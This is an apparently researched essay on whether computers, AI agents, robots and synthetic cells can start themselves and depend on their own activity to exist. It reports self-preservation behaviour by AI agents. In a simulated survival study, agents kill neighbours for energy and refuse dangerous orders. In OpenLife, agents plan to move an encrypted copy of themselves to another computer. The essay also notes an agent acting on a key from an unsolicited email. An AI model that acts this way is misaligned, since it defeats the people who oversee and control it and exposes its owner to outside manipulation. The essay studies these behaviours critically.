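In the best-known calculation on the intelligent-design side, Stephen Meyer puts the chance of forming a working protein of 150 amino acids at 1 in 10¹⁶⁴, and the number of possible attempts in the universe at 10¹⁴⁰ at most. Higgs replies that the first working molecules were probably short RNAs. There are about 10²⁷ (4⁴⁵) possible strands as long as QT45, and many different strands can do the same job. Laboratories have repeatedly found working ribozymes in pools of about 10¹⁵ random strands. Higgs says people designed the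 selection procedure but not the molecules, whose structure they didn't know in advance.

Intelligent design would weaken the case for separating organisms from artifacts. If it were true, organisms would be artifacts, yet they would still feed, repair themselves and strive. Having a maker would then not prevent something from having an intrinsic impulse.

### What one crossing proves

The opposite argument is that unaided chemistry once produced life from non-living matter, so the transition is possible. This argument is sound but limited. It rules out the view that the laws of nature prevent non-living matter from becoming self-maintaining. If the transition took many small steps, as the Düsseldorf research suggests, then the difference between living and non-living matter also isn't categorical in the strong sense.

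But chemistry crossed the gap from reacting molecules to cells, not the one between computers and organisms. The molecules were already falling apart and re-forming at every stage, whereas a laptop's parts last for years without doing anything. The origin of life doesn't show that a series of small changes leads from a laptop to something that maintains itself, or that engineers could find such a series.

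Nobody knows how life began, but that doesn't undermine either argument, because we can know that something happened without knowing how. Doctors knew for about seventy years that aspirin relieved pain before anyone could explain why. Likewise, we know that the Earth once had no life and now has plenty. (If life arrived from another planet, the same question arises there.) Someone could still insist that a vital force or a designer helped life arise from nonliving matter, but the gaps in the chemistry are no evidence of either.

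The sceptic is also right that, without knowing how life began, we can't tell which features of the early chemistry were essential. Perhaps any system that copies itself and competes for materials would eventually start to maintain itself, or perhaps only molecules in water can. The origin of life shows that self-maintenance can begin without a maker, but we don't know what other kinds of system could acquire it.

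### Copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago looked for a similar beginning inside a computer. They asked whether self-replicating programs would appear if nobody wrote one or rewarded programs for copying. Earlier experiments had mostly studied what replicating programs do once they exist. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that in the 1990s Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program by hand and let it evolve in a system called Tierra, while John Koza found replicators by random search.

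They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were commands, so most of the code did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the halves again. The commands could overwrite any character in the pair, so programs changed themselves and each other. A soup full of copies compresses well, so the researchers watched for a sudden rise in how far they could compress the soup beyond what the mix of characters alone would allow.

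Replicators took over in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They were rarely present at the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one hand-written replicator. Takeovers happened about as often with random mutation turned off, so the researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote one another.

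Members of the same team have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a replicator before it spreads. The first replicator appeared in the soup after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but drawing random strings in which half the characters were commands took only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, although a replicator needs it to spread.

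One objection is that people built the computer, powered it and chose the language, and the choice of language matters a great deal. Two of the ten commands copy a character from one place to another, so copying was available from the start and only had to be organised. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicators appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 characters long, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

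Nobody designed the replicators, and this objection doesn't show otherwise. The first living things also depended on surroundings they didn't supply. They used energy from the sun or rocks, and nucleotides pair up because of laws of chemistry that no organism made. Copying needs a suitable medium in both cases, and replicators in a medium that people provided are just as unplanned.

The programs differ from organisms in what copying does for them. RNA strands decay, so a type of RNA survives only if its strands make copies faster than they fall apart. A program in the soup can be lost only while the computer is running, when it mutates or another program overwrites it. Copying helps its type survive that competition, but it doesn't repair the memory chips or supply current. If someone saves the soup to a disk and turns the computer off, the replicators do nothing, and they are all still there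 when it comes back on.

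## What sets a computer or an AI agent in motion?

When someone turns off a computer that is running a soup of programs, the replicators in it do nothing until the computer starts again. Nicholson lists turning on a computer as an example of external activation. Pressing the power button does less than it may seem to, and a timer or a network signal can replace it.

### From the wall socket to the first program

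A desktop computer connected to the mains is never completely off. Its power supply has a standby output, which Intel defines as a voltage present whenever mains power reaches the supply. This output powers the circuits that detect a signal to start. Once they detect one, the computer goes through these steps:

1. The motherboard signals the power supply to turn on its main outputs. The voltages rise, and when they have passed their minimum levels the supply sends back a signal called "power good".
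2. Meanwhile a reset signal stops the processor from doing anything, because circuits that are short of voltage make errors. O'Reilly's *386 Power-Up State* explains that on an early Intel processor this signal also put the chip into a known state, so that it always began in the same way.
3. An oscillator starts and settles. Its ticks carry the processor from one step to the next.
4. The reset signal ends, and the processor fetches its first instruction. According to Intel (2023), its processors always look for this at the same address, 16 bytes below the top of the range, so the computer's designers have to put a chip containing start-up code there.
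5. That code, the firmware, sets up the memory and other hardware and wakes any further processors.
6. The firmware loads the operating system from the disk and hands over to it.
7. The operating system's scheduler chooses which program runs next. A timer interrupts the processor many times a second, so the scheduler regains control even from a program that never stops.

Some steps in this process rely on a fixed delay or a race. Microchip's *Starting from Reset* describes a small chip that allows 64 milliseconds for its supply voltage to rise. The chip times this by counting 8,192 ticks of a 128-kilohertz oscillator, and never measures the voltage. In computers with several Pentium III processors, Intel explains, each processor broadcast a message, and the one whose message got through first ran the firmware, so nobody had to choose a processor.

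The reset gives some support to Nicholson's claim that a machine returns to a resting state after each use. After a reset, nearly all of the processor's registers, which hold the data it is working on, contain the same values whatever the computer was doing before. A new cell never begins from such a blank state. But a computer can also save the contents of its memory to disk before the power goes off and later resume where it stopped.

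### Starting without a person

A person is useful only for giving the signal that starts the sequence. Intel's *Sleep States* lists many other sources of that signal, including an alarm from the computer's clock, a message from the network and a newly connected USB device. Another setting makes the computer start whenever mains power returns after a cut, so an electrician repairing a power line could start it without knowing it exists.

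A computer can even set its own trigger. UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping* describes how the operating system, before putting the computer to sleep, sets the clock's alarm for the next event it must be awake for, such as an application's scheduled run. The alarm can then wake the computer with nobody present.

A person pressing the power button is also not always enough to start a computer. If a laptop's battery is too low, the chipset, which manages the power, stores the request and starts the computer once the battery has recovered. The chipset also turns the computer off if the processor gets dangerously hot. This is a kind of self-protection, but it works by stopping the computer, which is the opposite of how an organism protects itself.

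Intel's *PCH and System Power States* calls a deeper form of off "mechanical off". The computer enters it when someone removes the main battery or turns off a switch at the back. Only the clock still runs, and no alarm or network signal can start the computer until power returns. But the computer can't start because it lacks energy, which organisms also need.

### A call, a loop and a heartbeat

A language model can be idle on a computer that is running. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. A program calls the model by giving it some text. The procedure computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Nothing happens in the model between calls, and an ordinary call leaves the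 weights unchanged. Nicholson's vending machine is a fair analogy for a language model, and fits it better than it fits a laptop.

To make an agent, programmers put the model in a loop. The surrounding program describes tools to the model, such as a web browser or a way to run code. If the model's output includes a request for a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. One request from a person can therefore lead to hundreds of calls, each setting off the next. The loop usually ends when the model produces an answer without requesting another tool.

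A scheduler can replace the person's request. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents, has a feature called a heartbeat, which calls the model every 30 minutes by default. It sends a fixed message in place of a user's message, with instructions to read a checklist, follow it, and reply with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that phrase, so the user hears from the agent only when it has something to report. Setting the interval to zero turns the heartbeat off. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature, which sends its prompt as an ordinary user message whenever the conversation is idle and the interval has passed.

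When an agent like this appears to speak first, the model is answering a message that a person wrote in advance and a timer sent. Each of OpenClaw's heartbeats costs its owner money, whereas the heart's pacemaker cells, which also keep their own time, help to keep themselves alive by beating.

The owner pays for an assistant that can act before anyone asks. In a sample checklist from OpenClaw, the agent looks through its owner's inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, checks in with the owner if nothing else is pending.

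### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but can do whatever we know how to order it to do.

Lovelace's remark is about where the content of a machine's output comes from, not what starts the machine. A church clock strikes noon without anyone prompting it but originates nothing. A chess program may find a move that none of its programmers would have thought of, even though someone had to start the game.

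Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her evidence gave her no reason to think machines could originate anything, but didn't show that they couldn't. Turing also disputed the idea that machines can never surprise us. They often surprised him, he wrote, partly because he did his own calculations hastily. He thought the idea rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also doubted that anyone could be certain their own original work hadn't grown from what others had taught them.

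Turing was right that a machine can follow orders and still surprise whoever gave them. However, surprise is a weak test of whether the machine originated what it did, because dice surprise us too.

Later in the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace with a comparison that fits AI agents better. Someone puts an idea into a machine, it responds, and then it falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes. An atomic pile below a critical size behaves the same way when a neutron enters it, but in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are below the critical size and a few are above it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it.

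If each idea leads on average to k further ideas, a single idea produces an average total of 1 + k + k² + … ideas, including the first. When k is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − k), so a machine with a k of 0.5 would average two ideas before stopping. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. On this picture, how much follows from a trigger matters much more than where the trigger came from.

### Agents without a task

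Feeding a model's output back to it as input is a rough way to try Turing's experiment. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models from four companies, running each model three times for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the program called the model again and gave it its last reply as a note to itself. The agents could only store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Szeider told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted.

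All 18 runs produced organised activity. In seven runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, designed an algorithm based on how ants lay scent trails, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code, since it had no way to run it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. An agent running on Gemini wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

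The kind of activity depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three. Szeider set the models' randomness very low, which would make runs more alike, but Grok 4 produced a different kind of activity each time despite having one of the lowest settings.

Szeider's program also compared each agent's reflections from cycle to cycle and warned the agent when they became too similar, which rarely happened. The agents were still producing varied reflections after ten cycles, so they had not gone quiet like Turing's struck string. But ten cycles is a short test, and the program called the model again whether or not its output was still new.

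The instructions also came close to giving the agents a task, since they described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to proactively choose what to explore. According to the instructions, there were no external triggers, but a program outside the model triggered every cycle. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data.

None of the agents asked for more capabilities, tried to continue past the end of its run or complained about existing only in cycles. An intrinsic impulse, as defined here, serves the system's continued existence, so this is some evidence that the agents lacked one. It is weak evidence because nothing in the set-up threatened the agents, and they could have done little about a threat except write to the operator.

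### Agents that can run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents at risk of dying in a simulated world, a 30-by-30 grid with energy scattered over it. Moving used two units of an agent's energy and staying still used one. An agent that ran out died, and the program removed it. The agents, which had no instructions to survive, could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

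In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy in the world. Each had about 10 to 20 steps to live, and killing the other could at most double that. In another experiment, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, sometimes by a safe route and sometimes across a poisoned area that they said would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents running on each model did what each column describes.

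| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
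| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed survival-oriented behaviour and probably acquired it from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. That source is plausible, but the word "instinct" is harder to justify, because the two experiments gave different results about which models have one. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but gave its own energy away.

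The sample is also small. The percentages and their spread fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six when the instructions added that it was a player in a simulation game. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop shows the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct rather than from strategic play. It could equally show that the model was continuing a story and the added sentence changed the kind of story.

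The agents did have a reason to think about death, because they had been told that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could get more by killing another agent. In Szeider's experiment, which also included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody mentioned death and neither model tried to prolong its run. An agent that "died" in the simulation was an entry in a program, and its death did not affect the model that had been choosing its moves.

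### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) took these results as a hint that language models may already have something like the impulse and lack only a place to act on it. They tried to provide that place by giving six agents internet access, money to spend and no task except, in effect, to keep going. Two ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on the smaller Gemma. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

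The system was built on OpenClaw, so a heartbeat woke each agent. Since the model retains nothing between calls, each agent kept a store of memories and some files describing who it was and how it should act. It read the files when it woke and could rewrite them for the next time. Other programs ran in the background, including one that sent the agent suggestions for what it could do now and one that sent it a reflective question.

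Every call to a model reduced the agent's budget, and running out of money counted as death. At first the heartbeat came every five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget waking in the night and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and later let the agents set it themselves.

The agents began with $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with a basic income of $15 a day. An agent called sami collected its essays into a short book and made the project's first sale in June, on day 85, when a stranger bought a copy for $5, enough to cover eight hours at $15 a day. By then the basic income had come to more than $500.

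Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why the agents failed to earn money. First, websites require phone numbers and use puzzles to keep out machines, so an agent can hardly open an account without human help. Second, the agents were much better at solving problems that people gave them than at finding the problems they needed to solve to keep going. The second reason matters more here, because an intrinsic impulse should help an agent find those problems.

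#### How they measured spontaneity

The researchers sorted about 10,500 messages that the agents posted on Discord, a chat service. They counted a message as a reaction if a person or another agent had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first nearly all the messages were reactions, but by the end most were spontaneous.

This measures how quiet the chat had been, which is only loosely related to what triggered the message. A message that an agent wrote because its heartbeat had just woken it counts as spontaneous if nobody else had posted recently. The measure also depends on how busy the chat is. Suppose other people and agents post at random, at an average rate of λ messages a minute. The chance that none of them has posted in the last 15 minutes is then

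e^(−15λ)

With 100 such messages a day, this is about 35 per cent, and with 50 a day, about 59 per cent. A quieter chat therefore raises the spontaneous share even if the agents behave as before. This may help explain why the share stayed high after 9 May, when the allowance limited the agents' activity and the total number of messages fell. It can't explain the earlier rise, because the number of spontaneous messages was then rising along with their share.

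The steep rise in spontaneous messages followed changes to the agents' instructions and records. OpenClaw's standard instructions described the agent as a personal assistant that should have no goals of its own, should not pursue self-preservation, and should stay silent when it had nothing to do. In late April the researchers removed this text and instead described the agent as artificial life living in the real world. They also relabelled the records that the agents read, replacing "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other".

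Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate anything that emerged by itself from the effect of the new wording. The agents may have spoken up because someone told them that they were alive. Their earlier silence is weak evidence too, since the original text included an instruction to be quiet. Either way, how often these agents spoke first depended heavily on a few sentences that people wrote.

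The researchers also list other problems. The experiment had no comparison group. They kept adding tools and background programs during the run, often because the agents asked for them. People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and could stop any agent at any time. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life. The topic came up from time to time, so some of their writing about themselves may repeat what they had read.

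The agents were also easy to trigger from outside. One agent accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Sami built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one.

### What an internal trigger achieves

A timer inside the system refutes the claim that a computer does nothing until someone acts on it. The timer also matters in practice because an agent that starts by itself can detect a problem nobody asked it about, or waste a night's budget while nobody is monitoring it.

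In OpenLife, people set the timer at first, so the real trigger was still outside the system. Later the agents could change the interval themselves, just as an operating system sets its own alarm. People did write the software that does this, but that concerns how the system came to exist rather than what triggers it, and no organism arranged its own existence either.

Whether an action is triggered from inside or outside is also a poor guide to whether it belongs to the one who performs it. Someone who gets up when an alarm clock rings is responding to an external trigger, but nobody thinks this makes them a machine.

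The heartbeat therefore changes the answer to only one of the four questions about self-starting, the question of what triggers a particular act. People still built the agent and first set it running, and a data centre still supplies its energy, but neither fact distinguishes it from organisms. The remaining question is whether the agent ceases to exist when its activity stops.

OpenLife's budget was meant to make the answer yes, but in one respect it has the opposite effect. An organism has to act to hold off decay. An OpenLife agent spends money each time it acts, so acting brings its end closer unless it earns more than it spends. With the heartbeat off, the $600 would have lasted indefinitely. A starving animal also uses up its reserves by moving, but it keeps using them even when it lies still.

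"Death" in OpenLife is also much less final than the word implies. When the money runs out, the agent's files remain on a disk and the model's weights remain in the company's data centre. If someone added money to the account a year later, the next heartbeat could restart the agent from its files, provided the company still offered the model. The agents drew up a plan to move an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer if its host failed.

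## Could an engineered system depend on its own activity to exist?

OpenLife tied an agent's survival to its activity through a bank balance, which could run out without any part of the agent decaying. In other systems, engineers have tried to make survival depend physically on activity. These systems differ mainly in how much of themselves their activity sustains. It may sustain a single variable, or the energy supply, or the number of parts, or, in a synthetic cell announced in July 2026, some of the molecules that make up the system.

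### Holding a variable steady

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the others, so a push on one magnet disturbed all four. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch kept changing its unit's connections among 25 preset values until the magnets settled. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the machine usually reached a combination that let the magnets settle again.

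The magnets stood for what Ashby called essential variables. In an animal these include body temperature and blood glucose, and the animal survives only while they stay within bounds. As Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Ashby left materials out of his definition of survival so that it could apply to any system. Engineers can therefore give a machine a survival condition by picking a variable and its limits. But a machine can then "die" without anything happening to its body. The homeostat's magnets could stay at the end of their range all day without damaging it. People supplied its current and parts, and set the limits.

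The homeostat searched blindly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how an animal could instead learn which actions keep its variables steady. They use reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. The theory usually takes the reward as given, but they derive it from the state of the body.

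They first define a drive, D, which measures how far the body's variables h₁, h₂ and so on are from their set points h₁*, h₂* and so on:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants m and n control how steeply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For a single variable with a set point of 10 and m = n = 1, the drive is the distance from 10. Food that raises the level from 6 to 8 cuts the drive from 4 to 2, giving a reward of 2. The same food eaten at 10 overshoots the set point to 12 and gives a reward of −2. Real animals value food more when they are hungrier, and the theory reproduces this if n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for instance, the drive is the square of the distance, so moving from 6 to 8 gives a reward of 12, while moving from 8 to 10 gives only 4.

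Under this definition, the rewards along any path add up to the difference between the first drive and the last, whatever happened in between. Suppose one animal goes from 6 to 8 to 10, while another drops from 6 to 1 before recovering to 10. With m and n at 1 again, the first earns 2 + 2 and the second −5 + 9. Both total 4, even though the second animal nearly starved. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting future rewards solves this problem. If a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much, the totals become 3.8 and 3.1. With discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

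The theory also explains how animals can respond before anything has gone wrong. In an older experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then injected them with alcohol every day. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learners acquired the same response. An ordinary thermostat couldn't, because it responds only to the present temperature.

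In the simulation, though, temperature is a number, and nothing in the equations makes the learner stop working when it gets too low. Whether a low value would stop the learner depends on what, if anything, the number measures.

### Finding energy

A robot with a flat battery stops whether or not anyone has programmed a lower limit for its charge. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two wheeled robots in Bristol, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two valves (vacuum tubes) that acted as nerve cells. A charged tortoise approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. As its battery ran down, its amplifier weakened, so bright light no longer repelled it and the lamp in its hutch could attract it to the charger. Low charge changed the tortoise's behaviour through the physics of the circuit,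 without any stored set point. People supplied the tortoise's body, the hutch and the mains electricity.

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1998) uses the tortoises to separate three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist. In the second, it also has its own limited store of energy to spend on its behaviour. The tortoises meet this second definition, so robots like them might count as alive. But this sense takes the creature's body for granted, which no biologist would do. In the third sense, the thing also uses energy to build and maintain its body.

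The EcoBot robots got their energy from food through microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and pass electrons to an electrode. According to *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*, EcoBot-I ran on sugar and EcoBot-II on insects, and the robots used the electricity to move, sense and communicate. EcoBot-III added a gut that took in food and expelled waste.

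The bacteria in an EcoBot metabolise in Boden's third sense, since they rebuild themselves from the robot's food. They are the only part of the robot that maintains itself, and they don't rebuild its motors or frame. A cow also relies on microbes to digest grass, but the cow's own cells make the gut the microbes live in, whereas people made the rest of the EcoBot and took its bacteria from nature.

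### Adding and replacing parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, tried to build robots whose bodies could grow. They required each robot to grow by its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and allowed outsiders to supply only energy and robot parts. The robots are built from Truss Links, battery-powered bars that weigh 280 grams, extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnetic connector at each end. One link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but three can form a triangle that steers, and six can form a tetrahedron that topples over obstacles.

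In the main experiment, six links crawled on a sloping course 3.9 metres long. They formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined together, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope. The gain came entirely from quicker steps, which took 16 seconds instead of 36 but covered less ground on average, 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27.

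Another robot replaced a "dead" link. It latched on to a fresh one, let the dead one roll away down the slope, toppled twice to get into position, and picked up the replacement. It was walking again just over six minutes after it began.

A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all these physical experiments. Folding the tetrahedron was so difficult that the researchers adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned to steer. They also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, in which the links received random commands. The shape that comes just before the tetrahedron formed in 44.3 per cent of these runs, and the tetrahedron in none. Wyder and colleagues infer that links acting at random could still "grow", given more runs and more time. The operator's success shows that the links can form a tetrahedron, but not how long they would take to form one by chance.

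*Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes between machines that assemble copies of themselves from supplied materials and systems that continuously synthesise their own parts. The Truss robots only assemble. They can fetch a link but can't make one, and each link costs more than $200 in materials.

Taking in ready-made parts doesn't automatically disqualify a system, however. The human body can't make nine of the twenty amino acids it needs to build proteins, and Wyder and colleagues compare their links to amino acids. But a Truss Link is much more complete than an amino acid. It arrives with a motor, a battery and a controller, and can crawl by itself, while an amino acid does very little until a cell builds it into a protein.

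Self-production is also harder for large robots than for cells. *Self-Concern Across Scales* cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that molecules in a cell are always in motion, so metabolism can work by biasing movements that would happen anyway. A 280-gram bar, however, stays where it is until a motor moves it. Engineers who work with molecules don't face this obstacle.

### Making molecules

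In July 2026 Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced a synthetic cell called SpudCell. *A Chemically Defined Synthetic Cell Capable of Growth and Replication*, a preprint by Gaut and colleagues, describes the cell. The group filled lipid bubbles with DNA, proteins and other nonliving molecules. *SpudCell, what is that?*, by Calles, gives an engineer's account of the result. SpudCell's genome is 90,300 base pairs long, split across seven circles of DNA. It includes 34 of the 38 genes for the mixture that copies the cell's DNA and makes its proteins.

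SpudCell eats smaller bubbles, called feeder cells, which contain ribosomes, proteins and raw materials. It makes a membrane protein that sticks to tags on the feeders, so that the two bubbles fuse. There are usually more feeders than SpudCell can use, and the amount of this protein limits how fast it feeds. Ribosomes make the feeding protein, which brings in more ribosomes, so SpudCell has a small loop of the kind that Montévil and Mossio describe.

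To divide, SpudCell makes a second membrane protein, which collects bulky molecules that the researchers add to the surrounding liquid. These molecules crowd together on the membrane until it bends and a daughter cell buds off. In most of the evolution experiments, the researchers divided the cells mechanically to get higher yields. They fed the cells for 12 hours, pushed them through pores two micrometres wide, and repeated this up to five times. A variant that made more of the feeding protein reached about 60 per cent of a mixed population after five rounds, and 70 per cent when feeders were scarce. This was selection, but the researchers had made the variant themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA is too accurate to produce useful mutations.

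After five rounds the cells falter, and nobody is sure why. One possible reason is that only about 30 per cent of them still have all seven circles of DNA, because nothing in the cell shares the circles out when it divides. Another, suggested by the bioengineer Michael Jewett in Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, is that the ribosomes become too thinly spread.

If a SpudCell doubles in size before each division, after five rounds only 1/32 of its material, about 3 per cent, comes from the original cell. Matter passes through it while its form roughly persists, as Jonas and Nicholson emphasise about organisms. But most of the new material is supplied ready-made. SpudCell has no genes for ribosomes, for the transfer RNA that brings them amino acids, or for processing food. It also can't make EF-Tu, which accounts for about half the protein by mass in the standard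 mixture its makers adapted.

Ribosomes will be especially hard to add. Each contains more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* reports that about a third of the ribosomes in a bacterium make parts for other ribosomes. SpudCell's ribosomes come from *Escherichia coli*.

Adamala doesn't think SpudCell is alive, although she told Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) of the *New York Times* that "life is not binary". In the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, she says that growth and replication need no "mysterious magical spark". SpudCell is good evidence for this, since its makers added no such thing. It doesn't show that people can make such a cell without earlier life, because living bacteria made its ribosomes.

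Every organism needs something from outside, so being fed by people doesn't by itself count against SpudCell. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* proposes that a synthetic cell isn't autonomous if, over more than several generations, its metabolism, boundary or heritable control depends on a highly specific input that it can't make for itself. Sugar is not very specific, since many organisms can use it for many purposes, but a working ribosome is about as specific as an input can be.

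By this standard SpudCell falls short on metabolism, and also on its boundary, because it gets its lipids from feeders. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* describes lipid bubbles whose genome encodes only six proteins, copies itself and directs the making of new membrane. But Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, doubted that genetic, membrane and metabolic systems would form a working cell if engineers developed them separately and combined them late. SpudCell is some evidence against this, since Adamala's group combined methods from several laboratories. However, its loss of DNA circles is the sort of coordination failure that worried Shirt-Ediss.

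Another group, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026), started with a bacterium. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, they killed cells of *Mycoplasma capricolum* with a drug that chemically links the strands of their DNA, then installed a synthetic *Mycoplasma* genome in the dead cells and obtained living ones. These cells make their own ribosomes and, like other bacteria, have to stay active to survive. So an engineered system can depend on its own activity to exist, if engineers can start with the remains of an organism. The bioengineer Drew Endy described SpudCell to Zimmer and Hernandez as "built, not born". The revived bacteria are partly built and partly born, because people made the genome and an ordinary bacterium made the first set of machinery that read it.

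### Giving a machine something at stake

Several researchers have proposed that a machine would act for its own sake if it had something to lose. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argued that giving an AI system a robot body doesn't achieve this, because what the robot responds to may still matter only to its designer. They said such systems lack constitutive autonomy, meaning that a system's own activity produces and maintains it as a distinct thing, and adaptivity, a concept they took from Di Paolo.

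Their two design principles follow from these requirements: an engineer should build a system that generates its own identity, and that regulates its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the limits of its own viability. The first principle is much more demanding because, although an engineer can quickly install a sensor and a limit, a system that generates its own identity has to form, at least partly, through its own activity. Froese and Di Paolo tried to model constitutive autonomy with evolutionary robotics, but acknowledged that their model didn't meet all the criteria.

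The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a more practical proposal in 2019. They asked whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors that could detect threats to their bodies and act to avoid them. They hoped that such robots would have something equivalent to feelings. A tear in a robot's skin is a real change to its body, unlike a low number in a simulation. But a robot that could detect a tear and not mend it would still depend on a mechanic.

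In *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), Candia-Rivera proposes AI systems that monitor their internal condition, such as their energy, heat or uncertainty, and change their goals when it deteriorates. (Interoception is the body's sensing of its own state.) One version of the reward is

r = r_task − λc

where r_task is the reward for the task, c is the cost of letting internal variables drift out of range, and λ sets how much that cost matters. Suppose a task pays 10 and doing it overheats the machine at a cost of 3. If λ is 1, the machine gains 7 by doing the task. If λ is 4, it loses 2 and does better to rest.

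Candia-Rivera suggests that such a reward may ensure that success at the task can't make up for severe internal instability. But as long as λ and c are finite, a large enough task reward can always outweigh that instability. The designer also chooses λ, and so decides how much the machine's own stability counts. Candia-Rivera acknowledges that embodied AI acts "without genuine concern" and has objectives that its designers imposed.

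### Who chose the set point?

Critics of these proposals often object that the designer, not the machine, chose the set point. If the point is only that the machine didn't choose it, the objection applies equally to a mouse, which didn't choose its body temperature. Whether it matters that a person chose the set point for a purpose is a separate question about artifacts. The objection is stronger when it concerns what would happen if someone changed the set point.

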